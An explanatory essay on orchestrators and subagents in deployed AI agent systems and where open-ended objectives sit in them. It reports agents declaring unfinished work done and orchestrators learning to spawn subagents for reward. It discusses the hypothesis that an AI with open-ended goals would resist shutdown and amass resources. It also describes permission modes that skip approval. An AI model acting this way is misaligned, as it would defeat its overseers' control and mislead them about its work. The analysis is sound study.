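# Orchestrators and subagents: where open-ended objectives sit in deployed AI agent systems

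## Orchestrators, subagents and open-ended objectives: the terms and the question

Most software developers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that works through a task by repeatedly using tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files, until it finishes. Many agent products of 2024 to 2026 split the work between an orchestrator, which plans and delegates, and subagents, which each carry out one limited piece. Every part of such a system works toward some objective. Some objectives can be completed, such as producing a list of prices, while open-ended ones, such as making more profit, have no point at which they are finished.

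According to a long-standing argument about AI risk, a capable machine with an open-ended goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. One reply is that people and firms have the open-ended goals and give their machines tasks that end. Whether this is true of the systems companies sell depends on how those systems are built, particularly on who writes the objective and what makes the system stop.

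### Agents and harnesses

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to act. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a command, and the software carries it out and puts the result into the model's next input. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions of the word by asking on Twitter, and usage still varies. Weber (2026) surveys 22 systems in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* and applies the word to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.

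Developers call the software around the model the harness. It feeds the model its prompts, runs its tool calls, enforces permissions, and starts and ends its turns. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes the operational configuration in the harness as well as the code. A common shorthand, used in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), is that an agent equals a model plus a harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, are both harnesses in this sense.

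In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working environment. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, when control goes back to the user. A turn is the whole process from receiving an input to handing back control, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls.

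Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Tests are automated checks that programmers write to confirm that their code works as intended. The model might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user sets the goal but doesn't have to name the files or commands, because the model chooses the steps.

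It is less clear what ends the loop. According to Hugging Face's glossary, the harness decides when to stop, while in Bolin's account a turn ends when the model stops calling tools. The two descriptions are compatible, because the harness applies the stopping rule and the model's output triggers it. By default, then, the model judges whether its own work is finished. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code acknowledges that unless the user supplies some check, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself".

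Such a check is a completion condition, a stated test that a system uses to determine whether a task is done. One example is a passing test suite. A separate model or script that applies the test is an evaluator. Evaluators need specific criteria. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) reports that an evaluator with no criteria beyond whether the output is "good" will approve any output.

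A budget is a limit on time, turns, number of agents or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). It stops the work whether or not the agent has met the objective, so a run that reaches its time limit may have accomplished nothing. Developers often group budgets with completion conditions. Anthropic, for example, lists a time limit and an agent that judges whether an answer is sufficient as two ways to end a run.

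### Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator is the part of an agent system that divides a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. It may be a model, a program or both. A subagent is a model run that an orchestrator starts for one limited task, with its own instructions, tools and context (the text the model takes as input). Anthropic describes an automated code review built this way. The orchestrator assigns one subagent to look for security holes, another to check test coverage, a third to check style and a fourth to check how the code fits with the rest of the program. It then merges their findings into a single review. Each subagent stops once it has returned its result.

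Hugging Face points out that a subagent can reason, use tools and start further subagents. A subagent that starts others is also their orchestrator.

This design is now standard for coding. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, a loop of reasoning and acting that delegates to subagents. Weber compares these agents with older kinds of software. A copilot, the type of assistant that vendors embedded in office and business programs from 2023, typically makes two model calls for each request, one to work out what the user wants and one to do it, and the user can keep or correct each result. In an automated workflow, the designers set the sequence of steps in advance. In a coding agent, the model determines how many calls to make, and the user controls only the final result.

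That last entry is a little too strong, at least for Claude Code, whose users can interrupt a run with a keystroke or type a correction while it continues. Weber also classified the systems alone and relied mainly on vendors' documentation for the commercial ones. Still, there is a large difference between users who must approve each step, and so choose what happens next, and users who are free to interrupt, and so have only a veto.

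### Bounded and open-ended objectives

A utility function makes the contrast between the two kinds of objective exact. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Write *x* for the state of the world when the agent stops. For the request to fix the failing tests, a simple utility function is:

*U*(*x*) = 1 if all tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

The highest value is 1, and the agent can reach it. After that no further edit raises the number. This is a bounded task: a task with a reachable end state after which further action adds nothing. For a business that wants to make money, the function is instead:

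*U*(*x*) = profit = revenue − costs.

An open-ended objective can never be fully achieved, so more effort or resources could always improve the result. Maximizing profit is one example. Whatever the profit, a slightly larger one would be better, and more capital, staff or thought might produce it.

Extra resources have different value under the two functions. Let *V*(*r*) be the best expected utility an agent can obtain with resources *r*. For the test suite, *V* rises until *r* is large enough to fix the tests, then stays flat. For profit, *V* keeps rising, though perhaps slowly.

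A budget is a cap on *r*. Suppose an agent has the objective of raising a shop's profit and reaches its budget of 100,000 tokens after adding $500 a month. The cap ends the work but doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. The objective is still open-ended, because $501 would have been better and another 100,000 tokens might have achieved it. With the same budget, the agent with the failing tests might finish after 40,000 tokens and have no use for the other 60,000. So when an agent stops at a limit, we can tell which kind of objective it had by asking whether a higher limit would have helped it.

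Bounded tasks sometimes need budgets too. Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that some early versions of their research agents kept "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources". Finding a document is a bounded task if the document exists. If it doesn't, the agent can't reach the end state and keeps searching until it hits a limit or is allowed to report failure.

Whether an objective is open-ended doesn't depend on its size. Moving a large body of code from one software framework to another can occupy a whole team of agents, and Anthropic uses it as an example of work that suits long-lived agents better than short-lived subagents. It is still bounded, because it is finished once every service runs on the new framework and passes its tests. "Make the website faster" has no such end point, even though one agent could spend just an afternoon on it. The number of model calls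 doesn't determine whether an objective is open-ended either. Weber labels the number of calls that coding agents make "open, unbounded", meaning that nobody fixes it in advance, but an agent may need an unpredictable number of calls to finish a task with a definite end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might still go on acquiring resources without limit. It cannot be certain that it made exactly 32 good ones, so it keeps checking. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is 99 percent sure of success and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second 0.0009, and the third 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that maximizes expected utility never stops if checking doesn't reduce its utility. If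 each check reduces its utility by 0.001, it checks once and stops.

A bounded utility function is therefore not quite enough to make an agent stop. Either further effort has to reduce the agent's utility, or the completion condition has to be an event the harness can detect, such as a script reporting that the tests passed. Deployed systems usually have both. Bostrom was describing an ideal maximizer, whereas a harness that ends the turn when the model stops calling tools does so regardless of how sure the model is that it has finished.

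### Why the location of the objective matters

People worried about machines with open-ended goals before language-model agents existed. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot that values only playing chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own measure, and it will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to the harm this does to others. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, since it would play less chess with a different one.

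Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include surviving, preserving present goals and acquiring resources. Bostrom attached conditions that matter for present-day software. The reason to survive applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Acquiring resources is worthwhile if the agent can get them easily, which may not be the case for an agent with poor technology or strong competitors. The reason to preserve goals applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals as it learns more. For example, an agent that compiles a price list purely as a means to a marketing campaign has no reason to preserve the goal of compiling it.

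The reply mentioned at the outset disputes only how this logic applies. On this view, people and companies have always had open-ended goals, but they give an agent only a piece of work. Willison puts it bluntly: humans can form their own goals and act on them, and AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". OpenAI's definition of an agent, which Willison recorded in October 2025, likewise describes a system that works independently "on behalf of the user". Eric Drexler has defended a fuller form of this position, and Gwern Branwen has argued that economic pressure works against it. Even Willison's short version has a gap, though. Willison considered specifying in the definition of an agent that a *user* sets the goal, but decided against it because in subagent systems another model already does. A goal can also come from a person and still be open-ended when it reaches the machine.

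The first popular agents of this kind received their goals in just that way. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on March 30, 2023, and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI at about the same time. Each connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to software that let it break a broad goal into tasks of its own. The README file of *babyagi* describes an infinite loop that takes the first task on a list, has the model complete it, stores the result, and creates new tasks from earlier results and "a predefined objective". Nakajima's first idea was a company that GPT-4 would run by itself, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, and only later did Nakajima conclude that the design worked better as a task-oriented agent. An infinite loop has no completion condition. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that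 the most immediate risk was an accidental large bill from OpenAI, which amounts to saying that the users' money was the budget. (The goal modes in 2026 coding agents add the missing test.)

### The four questions, and a shop

To locate an objective, it therefore helps to ask four questions beyond whether a human started the program: who sets the objective, who may change it, who chooses the next step, and who decides when to stop. These questions correspond fairly closely to the argument about convergent reasons. Those reasons derive from whatever objective the agent has, so the objective's source and wording matter. A tendency to guard a goal is a problem only where somebody else might want to change the goal. Acquiring resources takes particular steps, which a person, a program or a model has to choose. Shutdown is a decision to stop, and an agent can resist it only if it has some influence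 over that decision.

The answers also distinguish planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) from execution decisions (how to do it). Someone who leaves every execution decision to a model may still make all the planning decisions.

In an invented example, the owner of a garden shop wants more profit and asks an agent product to prepare a spring campaign: six emails and a discount plan, with spending under $2,000, ready for approval by March 1. The orchestrator divides up the work and tells one subagent to list the current prices of twelve products at five competitors in a table, with a link for each price and "not found" where a shop does not publish one. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers say a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The orchestrator's instruction covers most of these. The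 owner is also the operator, meaning the person or firm that deploys an agent system and sets its instructions and permissions. In a chain of shops, the owner and the operator could be different people.

| | Owner: more profit | Orchestrator: spring campaign | Subagent: price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The owner | The owner, in the request | The orchestrator |
| Who may change it? | The owner | The owner; the orchestrator may revise its plan but not the request | The orchestrator, or the owner by intervening |
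| Who chooses the next step? | The owner | The orchestrator | The subagent |
| Who decides when to stop? | The owner, who never has to | The orchestrator ends its turn; the owner approves the campaign or sends it back | The subagent, once a script confirms that all 60 cells are full; a 30-minute budget applies in any case |

Only the left-hand column holds an open-ended objective. The price list is strictly bounded, with a utility of 1 if all 60 cells hold a price or "not found" and 0 otherwise. Allowing "not found" means the task can be finished even if a competitor publishes no prices. The campaign is bounded more loosely, because it ends when the owner approves it and the owner could be hard to please. A small change in wording, such as asking for the most profitable campaign possible, would have given the orchestrator an objective with no end, although the deliverables and the deadline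 might have looked the same.

Now suppose the owner instead asks the system to keep raising the shop's profit. A person has still set the objective, and the answer to the first question is the same as before. But the orchestrator now makes the planning decisions under that objective, including whether to run a campaign at all, how much to spend on it and what to try next. If the orchestrator pursues profit consistently, a larger advertising account is useful to it every month, and a shutdown in May would prevent it from making sales in June. The right-hand column of the table would stay the same. The subagent would still have 60 prices to find and would still terminate when it had found them, so someone who inspected only the subagents could not tell which request the owner had made.

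## How an orchestrator hands tasks to subagents

The garden shop's price list was a bounded task only because the orchestrator wrote it that way. Anthropic has published the prompts that govern this step in Research, its product that answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The company launched Research in April 2025 with the announcement *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) and explained its design that June in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A Chinese translation of the June post by the blogger ArthurChiao, *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (2025), reproduces the prompts in the original English.

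### From question to report

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for a comparison of the tax systems of EU countries. The question goes to the lead agent, Anthropic's name for the orchestrator, along with a long, fixed prompt. The lead agent first has to guess what the user cares about and what form the answer should take, because Anthropic forbids it to ask the user anything.

Next the lead classifies the question. A depth-first question, such as what caused the 2008 financial crisis, needs several perspectives on one issue. A breadth-first question divides into parts that agents can research separately. A straightforward question needs a single focused search. The tax comparison is breadth-first. The lead writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because its context holds 200,000 tokens and anything beyond that, possibly including the plan, is lost from the context.

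The lead doesn't yet have a list of countries, so Anthropic suggests starting one subagent to fetch it. The lead then chooses which metrics to compare, such as corporate tax rates, sales taxes or inheritance taxes, because the user didn't specify any. It runs four more subagents at the same time, one each for northern, southern, eastern and western Europe.

Each subagent works in its own context, so it has only the lead's brief and a standing prompt that Anthropic gives to all subagents. A brief needs an objective, an output format, tools and limits. Anthropic also asks the lead to include some background on the user's question, key questions to answer, good places to start and sources to avoid. Anthropic's example brief, about a semiconductor shortage, is a long paragraph. It names three chip manufacturers whose quarterly reports the subagent should read first, lists government websites,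 and asks for a dense report with dates and figures.

The subagent first sets itself a budget, from fewer than 5 tool calls for a simple task to 15 for a very difficult one. (Another passage in the prompt instead requires 5 to 10 calls.) The system terminates the subagent if it exceeds 20. The subagent then searches, reads, and adjusts its next query to what it has found. When it has what it needs, it calls complete_task, which sends a condensed report to the lead.

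The lead reads the reports and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it can start more subagents or change its plan. Anthropic instructs it to stop once further research has diminishing returns and it can give a "good enough answer". The lead must write the final report itself. A separate agent inserts the citations without altering the text. In the longer mode that Anthropic later added, the result can take up to 45 minutes.

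### Over-delegation and vague briefs

Much of the detail in these prompts is there to correct mistakes. According to Anthropic, early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. When the engineers watched the agents work step by step, they saw some continue searching after they already had sufficient results. The models were poor at judging how much effort a question deserved, so the engineers wrote rules for it into the lead's prompt:

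| Complexity of the question | Subagents | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | The tax deadline this year |
| Standard | 2 to 3 | A comparison of the top three cloud providers |
| Medium | 3 to 5 | The impact of AI on healthcare |
| High | 5 to 10, at most 20 | Birthplaces and ages of the Fortune 500 chief executives |

The lead agent still decides which row a question belongs in. It may also use more than 20 subagents if "strictly necessary", though Anthropic advises it to reorganize the work instead.

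The other problem was that the engineers at first let the lead agent write short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each was a reasonable reading of the brief, and none of the subagents could see what the others were doing. The example brief in the released prompt fixes this task by adding a date and a list of things to find out.

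The repaired brief is much clearer, but the task still isn't strictly bounded. A list of EU members is complete at 27 names, but a report on the semiconductor industry has no such endpoint, because another forecast or another factory's schedule would always improve it a little. The semiconductor subagent's work ends because of a cap on tool calls and an instruction to stop when the results are no longer improving. A higher cap would often have helped. So the subagents in Research are all short-lived, but some finish because of a budget and a stopping rule, not because their objective has an end.

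### What the extra tokens buy

On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 percent higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, but the increase is relative, so if the single agent had scored 40 percent, the group would have scored about 76 percent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

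Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a group uses almost four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic didn't hold token use equal in its comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2 percent gain came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it.

Anthropic attributes the advantage of subagents mostly to the additional tokens they can use. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 percent. These are correlations, but they fit the design, since several contexts together can take in more material than one can. A better model also helped a lot. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7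 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

A question like the one about board members kept benefiting from extra resources well beyond what a single agent could use, but straightforward questions gain little from extensive research. Under Anthropic's prompt, the lead is to use three subagents by default for most queries and add others only when they provide distinct value, since each one adds overhead.

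These numbers are old. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 date from May 2025, and the current Claude Code documentation, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, gives Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 as examples of models a subagent can run on. The way agents work together has also changed. In the 2025 Research system, the lead waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they ran, so one slow search could delay it a lot. In Claude Code, subagents now start in the background by default while the main agent keeps working. The main agent can send them follow-up messages or resume them after they stop, and they can start their own subagents down to a fixed depth. In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems because it had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel, but by April 2026 it was using Claude Code as its example of an orchestrator with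 subagents.

### Delegation as a choice between two actions

The same cycle has a compact formal version. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe any agent by four things:

*Φ* = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

*I* is the instruction, including the objective and the criteria for success. *C* is the context the agent receives, *T* is the set of tools it may use, and *M* is the model it runs on. For the garden shop's price list, *I* would be the request for 60 cells with "not found" where a price is missing, *C* would be the product and competitor names, *T* would be a web search and a page reader, and *M* might be a small, cheap model.

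The orchestrator has only two actions. Delegate(*Φ*) creates a subagent with those four properties and runs it. Finish(*y*) ends the whole process with the answer *y*. The orchestrator can't open a web page or run a command itself, so everything it learns about the task after the start comes from subagents. They typically return a short summary, any files or references they produced, and error messages if they failed.

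Ruan and colleagues then define what a good orchestrator is. For a user's goal *G* and a record *τ* of everything that happened, the aim is to maximize the expected value of

**1**{Success(*G*)} − *λ* · Cost(*τ*)

The first term is 1 if the system achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Cost can be tokens, tool calls, time or money, and *λ* sets how much each unit of it matters. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 per dollar and each subagent costs 20 cents, so each delegation subtracts 0.02. An orchestrator with a 90 percent chance of success should delegate again if another subagent would raise that to 93 percent, because the gain of 0.03 is more than 0.02. If the next subagent would raise it only to 94 percent, the gain is 0.01 and the orchestrator should finish. If *λ* were zero, the orchestrator would have a reason to keep delegating as long as its chances improved at all, as in Bostrom's paperclip problem.

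This formula is a standard for judging orchestrators, and a language model given the two tools doesn't necessarily calculate anything like it. Ruan and colleagues first tested models with no extra training. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, their system with Gemini 3 Flash solved 80 percent on the first attempt, compared with 66 percent for the best other framework they ran with that model. But on a set of real software bugs, with DeepSeek-V3.2, their system solved 76 percent and a simple single-agent program solved 84 percent.

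Training the orchestrator on examples of expert delegation raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. In another experiment, a second model repeatedly read the records of past runs and rewrote the orchestrator's standing instructions on how to delegate, which raised the score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5 percent. People still chose the measures of performance and cost that guided the second model.

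### What limits a subagent, and what it leaves out

Some of a subagent's limits are instructions in its brief, which the model may or may not follow, and the harness enforces others. For example, an orchestrator can write "do not edit files", or the operator can remove the editing tools so that the subagent can't call them even if it decides to.

In Claude Code, the harness enforces many limits on subagents. According to Anthropic, a subagent can't ask the user a question, schedule a later wake-up for itself or end the main conversation. It can skip permission prompts only if the main conversation already does. The operator can also cap its turns. When a subagent reaches the cap, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and the orchestrator can resume the subagent.

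A brief can combine these limits with a completion condition. Course slides from UT Austin include a brief for a subagent that must find out why a published schedule is out of date. The subagent must return the cause, the lines of code that prove it and one minimal fix. It may read files in two folders but edit nothing, and it stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. The task is almost fully bounded, although "testable" leaves some room for judgment.

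A narrow output format can also keep useful information from the orchestrator. Suppose the price-list subagent finds that one competitor is closing down and has marked everything at half price. The table has a cell for the price but none for the reason. So even though the instructions were correct and the subagent completed its task, the orchestrator may plan a spring discount to match a shop that will have closed by April.

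Anthropic gives a similar example from code review. A security subagent finds a login flaw that matters to the subagent assessing the overall design. The two can't communicate, so the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the information on. After several handoffs, critical details are often missing from the summaries. In its Research post, Anthropic avoids this "game of telephone" by having subagents save their full work as files and give the orchestrator only a reference. AOrchestra's subagents can return files too. Files preserve the details, but the orchestrator still has to decide to open them.

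Subagents' summaries also affect the decision to stop. The lead agent in Research relies on them to judge whether it has enough information, and a subagent that presents a forecast as an established fact can make unfinished work look finished. Anthropic therefore asks subagents to flag speculation and conflicts between sources. In one permission mode of Claude Code, a separate classifier reviews a subagent's work and final report before the main agent receives the report. The classifier checks the work against rules about what is allowed and doesn't check whether the report is accurate.

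### Workers that stay for the next task

Claude Code also has agent teams, which Anthropic classes as experimental and leaves off by default. A coordinator starts several agents as separate processes, and each agent persists across tasks, taking a new one from a shared list when it finishes the last. In a large code migration, an agent that stays with one service becomes familiar with its tests and dependencies, whereas each new subagent would have to learn them again. Agents in a team can also message each other directly, while subagents report only to the conversation that started them.

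A teammate can persist across tasks without having an open-ended objective, because every task on the list can be bounded and the teammate has nothing left to do when the list is empty. But finishing a task no longer ends the worker, so somebody has to determine when the whole job is over. Anthropic notes that this is harder than with subagents, since one teammate might take two minutes and another twenty. A teammate also has slightly more choice about its next step, because it picks its own tasks from the list. If an orchestrator with an open-ended objective kept adding tasks, the same workers could run indefinitely on bounded tasks alone.

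The two designs are less distinct than they were. A subagent in Claude Code can be resumed, and it can also have a memory directory that persists across conversations, so its notes about the project are available to the next subagent of the same kind.

### Training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning

Anthropic's 2025 system relied on prompts to make the lead agent delegate sensibly. Some developers now train this skill directly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rewards each attempt, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Agent Swarm, a part of its January 2026 model Kimi K2.5 that can coordinate up to 100 subagents at once, according to The Decoder.

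The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the company's Kimi Team, gives the reward as

*r* = *λ*₁ · *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because orchestrators in training tend to do all the work as a single agent, which the team calls serial collapse. With this reward, however, the orchestrator may start many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The team reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

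Training updates only the orchestrator, using a reward for the overall result. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the procedure treats what they return as part of the environment, like a web page. The team kept them fixed because a correct final answer doesn't mean every subagent did well, which would make it hard to assign credit among them.

The team limits the length of an attempt by what it calls critical steps. Each stage of an attempt counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent running in it. If the orchestrator takes 1 step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31. If it had divided the same 52 steps of work into 17, 17 and 18, the stage would have counted as 19. This rewards dividing work evenly. Critical steps measure time rather than total work, so ten subagents running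 side by side count no more than the slowest of them would alone. On searches for large numbers of items, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines how many of the items a system finds with how many of its answers are right, from 72.8 to 79.0 percent.

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) also keeps the subagents fixed but does penalize total cost. Its orchestrator proposes a milestone, an intermediate objective that someone could verify on its own. It then plans subtasks for that milestone, records which ones depend on others, and assigns each to a subagent. Once the results are in, it either proposes another milestone or ends the episode with a final answer.

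Liu and colleagues test whether a decision was good by returning to it, keeping everything that happened before, letting the orchestrator choose again and replaying what follows. Each milestone or plan then gets three rewards, including one for cost and one for what they call completeness. The cost reward is positive if the decision led to less spending than the alternatives at the same point. The completeness reward is 1 if the plan is well formed and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer is complete.

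The third reward is for performance. If *k* of the *n* attempts that followed a decision ended in a correct answer, the reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in *n* attempts. With four attempts, the reward is 0.5 for no successes, 0.78 for one, 0.92 for two and 0.996 for four, so the first success raises the reward far more than the last. Across seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

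Neither reward gives an orchestrator credit for taking on work beyond the task. But spurious parallelism shows that an orchestrator can learn to do what earns reward instead of what the developers wanted, in this case by creating more subagents. The people who design the training also decide what counts as success. Liu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer, which usually doesn't exist for a user's question in a real product.

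### The lead's discretion

How much the lead decides within its assigned task depends on how much the user has left out, and can range from almost nothing to almost everything. Two of Anthropic's examples of a straightforward question show this range. For the list of Fortune 500 companies, the lead chooses where to look, but the request already defines a complete answer. For "Tell me about bananas", the user leaves most of the planning to the lead, which decides whether the user wants botany, nutrition or trade, how much to write, and when to stop.

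The developers don't make these choices one by one either. Anthropic reports that agents starting from the same question may work differently, with one searching three sources and another ten. It therefore evaluates the finished report, using a model to grade accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Anthropic limits the range of choices through its prompts, where it sets the usual number of subagents, rules out research that could cause harm, and forbids the lead agent to write to the user's connected apps.

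For Research, the answers to the four questions are fairly clear. The user sets the overall objective, which the lead can misread but can't replace. The lead sets every subagent's objective, decides what to delegate next, and can change its own plan at any time. Subagents choose their own searches. The lead also decides, within Anthropic's rules, when the report is good enough. Once the report is finished, neither the lead nor the subagents have any further discretion.

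That last point depends on the request. Delegate and Finish would work just as well for an orchestrator told to keep raising a shop's profit, but Ruan and colleagues' formula would not, because no event would count as success. The designer would have to replace success in the formula with the amount of profit. The orchestrator would then have a reason to keep delegating as long as another subagent earned more than it cost.

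## Plans held in code, and how companies use them

In Anthropic's Research system, the lead agent reads each batch of reports and chooses what to delegate next. An ordinary program can make that choice instead. Suppose the owner of the garden shop wants competitors' prices every Monday. A short program could start one subagent for each of the five competitors (a loop), wait for all five tables, start another subagent for any table with an empty cell (a branch), and email the result to the owner. Models still read the web pages, but the program sets the steps and their order, so no model can decide to stop after three competitors.

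Such a program fits Weber's definition of a workflow, because no model plans the sequence during the run. A router allows slightly more choice. It is a model that matches a request to one of several tasks and calls the worker for that task. The designers still write the list of tasks, whereas an orchestrator creates its own.

Dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature that Anthropic released in late May 2026, don't fit this definition. A model writes a program, and the program then runs the subagents.

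### Who holds the plan

A table in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* sorts the ways of running a long task in Claude Code by who holds the plan. In shortened form:

| | Subagents | Agent teams | Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the next step | The main model, turn by turn | The lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where intermediate results go | The main model's context | A shared task list | Variables in the script |
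| Usual scale | A few tasks per turn | A handful of long-lived agents | Dozens to hundreds of agents per run |
| After an interruption | The turn starts again | The other agents keep running | The run can resume in the same session |

With subagents and teams, a model is the orchestrator. In a workflow, a script starts the subagents and keeps their results, and the main model receives only the final answer.

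Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a post by two of the company's engineers, describes three problems that arise when a model plans and executes a long task in one context. It may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own findings when it checks them. It also gradually loses track of the original objective, because the harness summarizes older text to save space, and the summary can omit details such as "don't do X".

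A loop over 50 items deals with the first problem, since it starts 50 subagents regardless of how the first 35 went. Giving the checking to a subagent with a separate context helps with the second. An instruction in the script stays the same throughout the run, which helps with the third. But each subagent can still do a careless job on its item, and if the model left out a requirement when it wrote the script, the requirement is missing from all 50 briefs. The engineers give examples of these problems but no figures on how much workflows reduce them.

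### From a request to a running script

In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer audits a web application to find any routes (the addresses at which it accepts requests) that don't check who is making the request. The programmer describes the task and either asks for a workflow or includes the keyword "ultracode". The model writes a script in JavaScript. Claude Code then shows the planned phases, and the programmer can start the run, read or edit the script first, or cancel. If the programmer starts the run, software called a runtime executes the script in the background, separately from the conversation.

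The script is only a few lines long:

1. It starts one subagent to list every code file in the routes folder and requires the answer in a fixed format, so that the script can use it as a list.
2. It starts one subagent for each file on the list, with a one-sentence brief to audit that file for missing authentication checks.
3. It discards any empty results and returns the rest.

If the folder contains 40 files, the run uses 41 subagents. The script can't open files or run commands, so the subagents do all the reading. None of them can change the order of the steps or skip to the end.

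The audit misses any file the first subagent leaves off its list, because no later step looks for missed files. The third step can also hide missing results. A subagent's result is empty if it failed or the user stopped it, so if two of the 40 audits fail, the script returns 38 without noting the missing two. The user could find the failures in a progress view that lists every subagent, but someone who read only the result might think the audit was complete. A model reading 38 reports for 40 files might have noticed the difference, but a script would detect it only if its author included a line to count the reports.

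### Limits and approval

The runtime allows at most 1,000 subagents in a run, a limit Anthropic says is meant to prevent runaway loops. By default, up to 16 can work at once, and the user can set this anywhere from 1 to 256. The user can pause or stop a run but can't give it new input. A run pauses by itself only when a subagent needs permission for an action or the account reaches a usage limit. Anyone who wants to approve the work stage by stage has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

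Other limits are only advice. By default, Claude Code tells the model to aim for fewer than 10 subagents, and it warns the user when a run schedules more than 25 subagents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The 40-file audit would exceed both subagent limits and keep running.

Whether anyone sees the plan before it runs depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks before starting a workflow |
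|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting file edits automatically | Before every run, unless the user has waived the question for that particular workflow in that project |
| Auto | Before the first launch only, and not at all if the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive, such as a call from another program | Never, though the operator's permission rules still apply to the launch |

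The waiver in the first row is available only for named workflows, so in those modes a script the model has just written always needs approval.

Users can also turn on ultracode for a whole session. The model then plans a workflow for every substantial task without being asked, and may run several in a row, one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. The setting turns off the size warning, and in auto mode it also removes the one remaining confirmation prompt before launch. A user who combines the two lets the model choose when to put a plan into code and loses the chance to see that plan before it runs. The subagents' actions still go through the usual permission checks.

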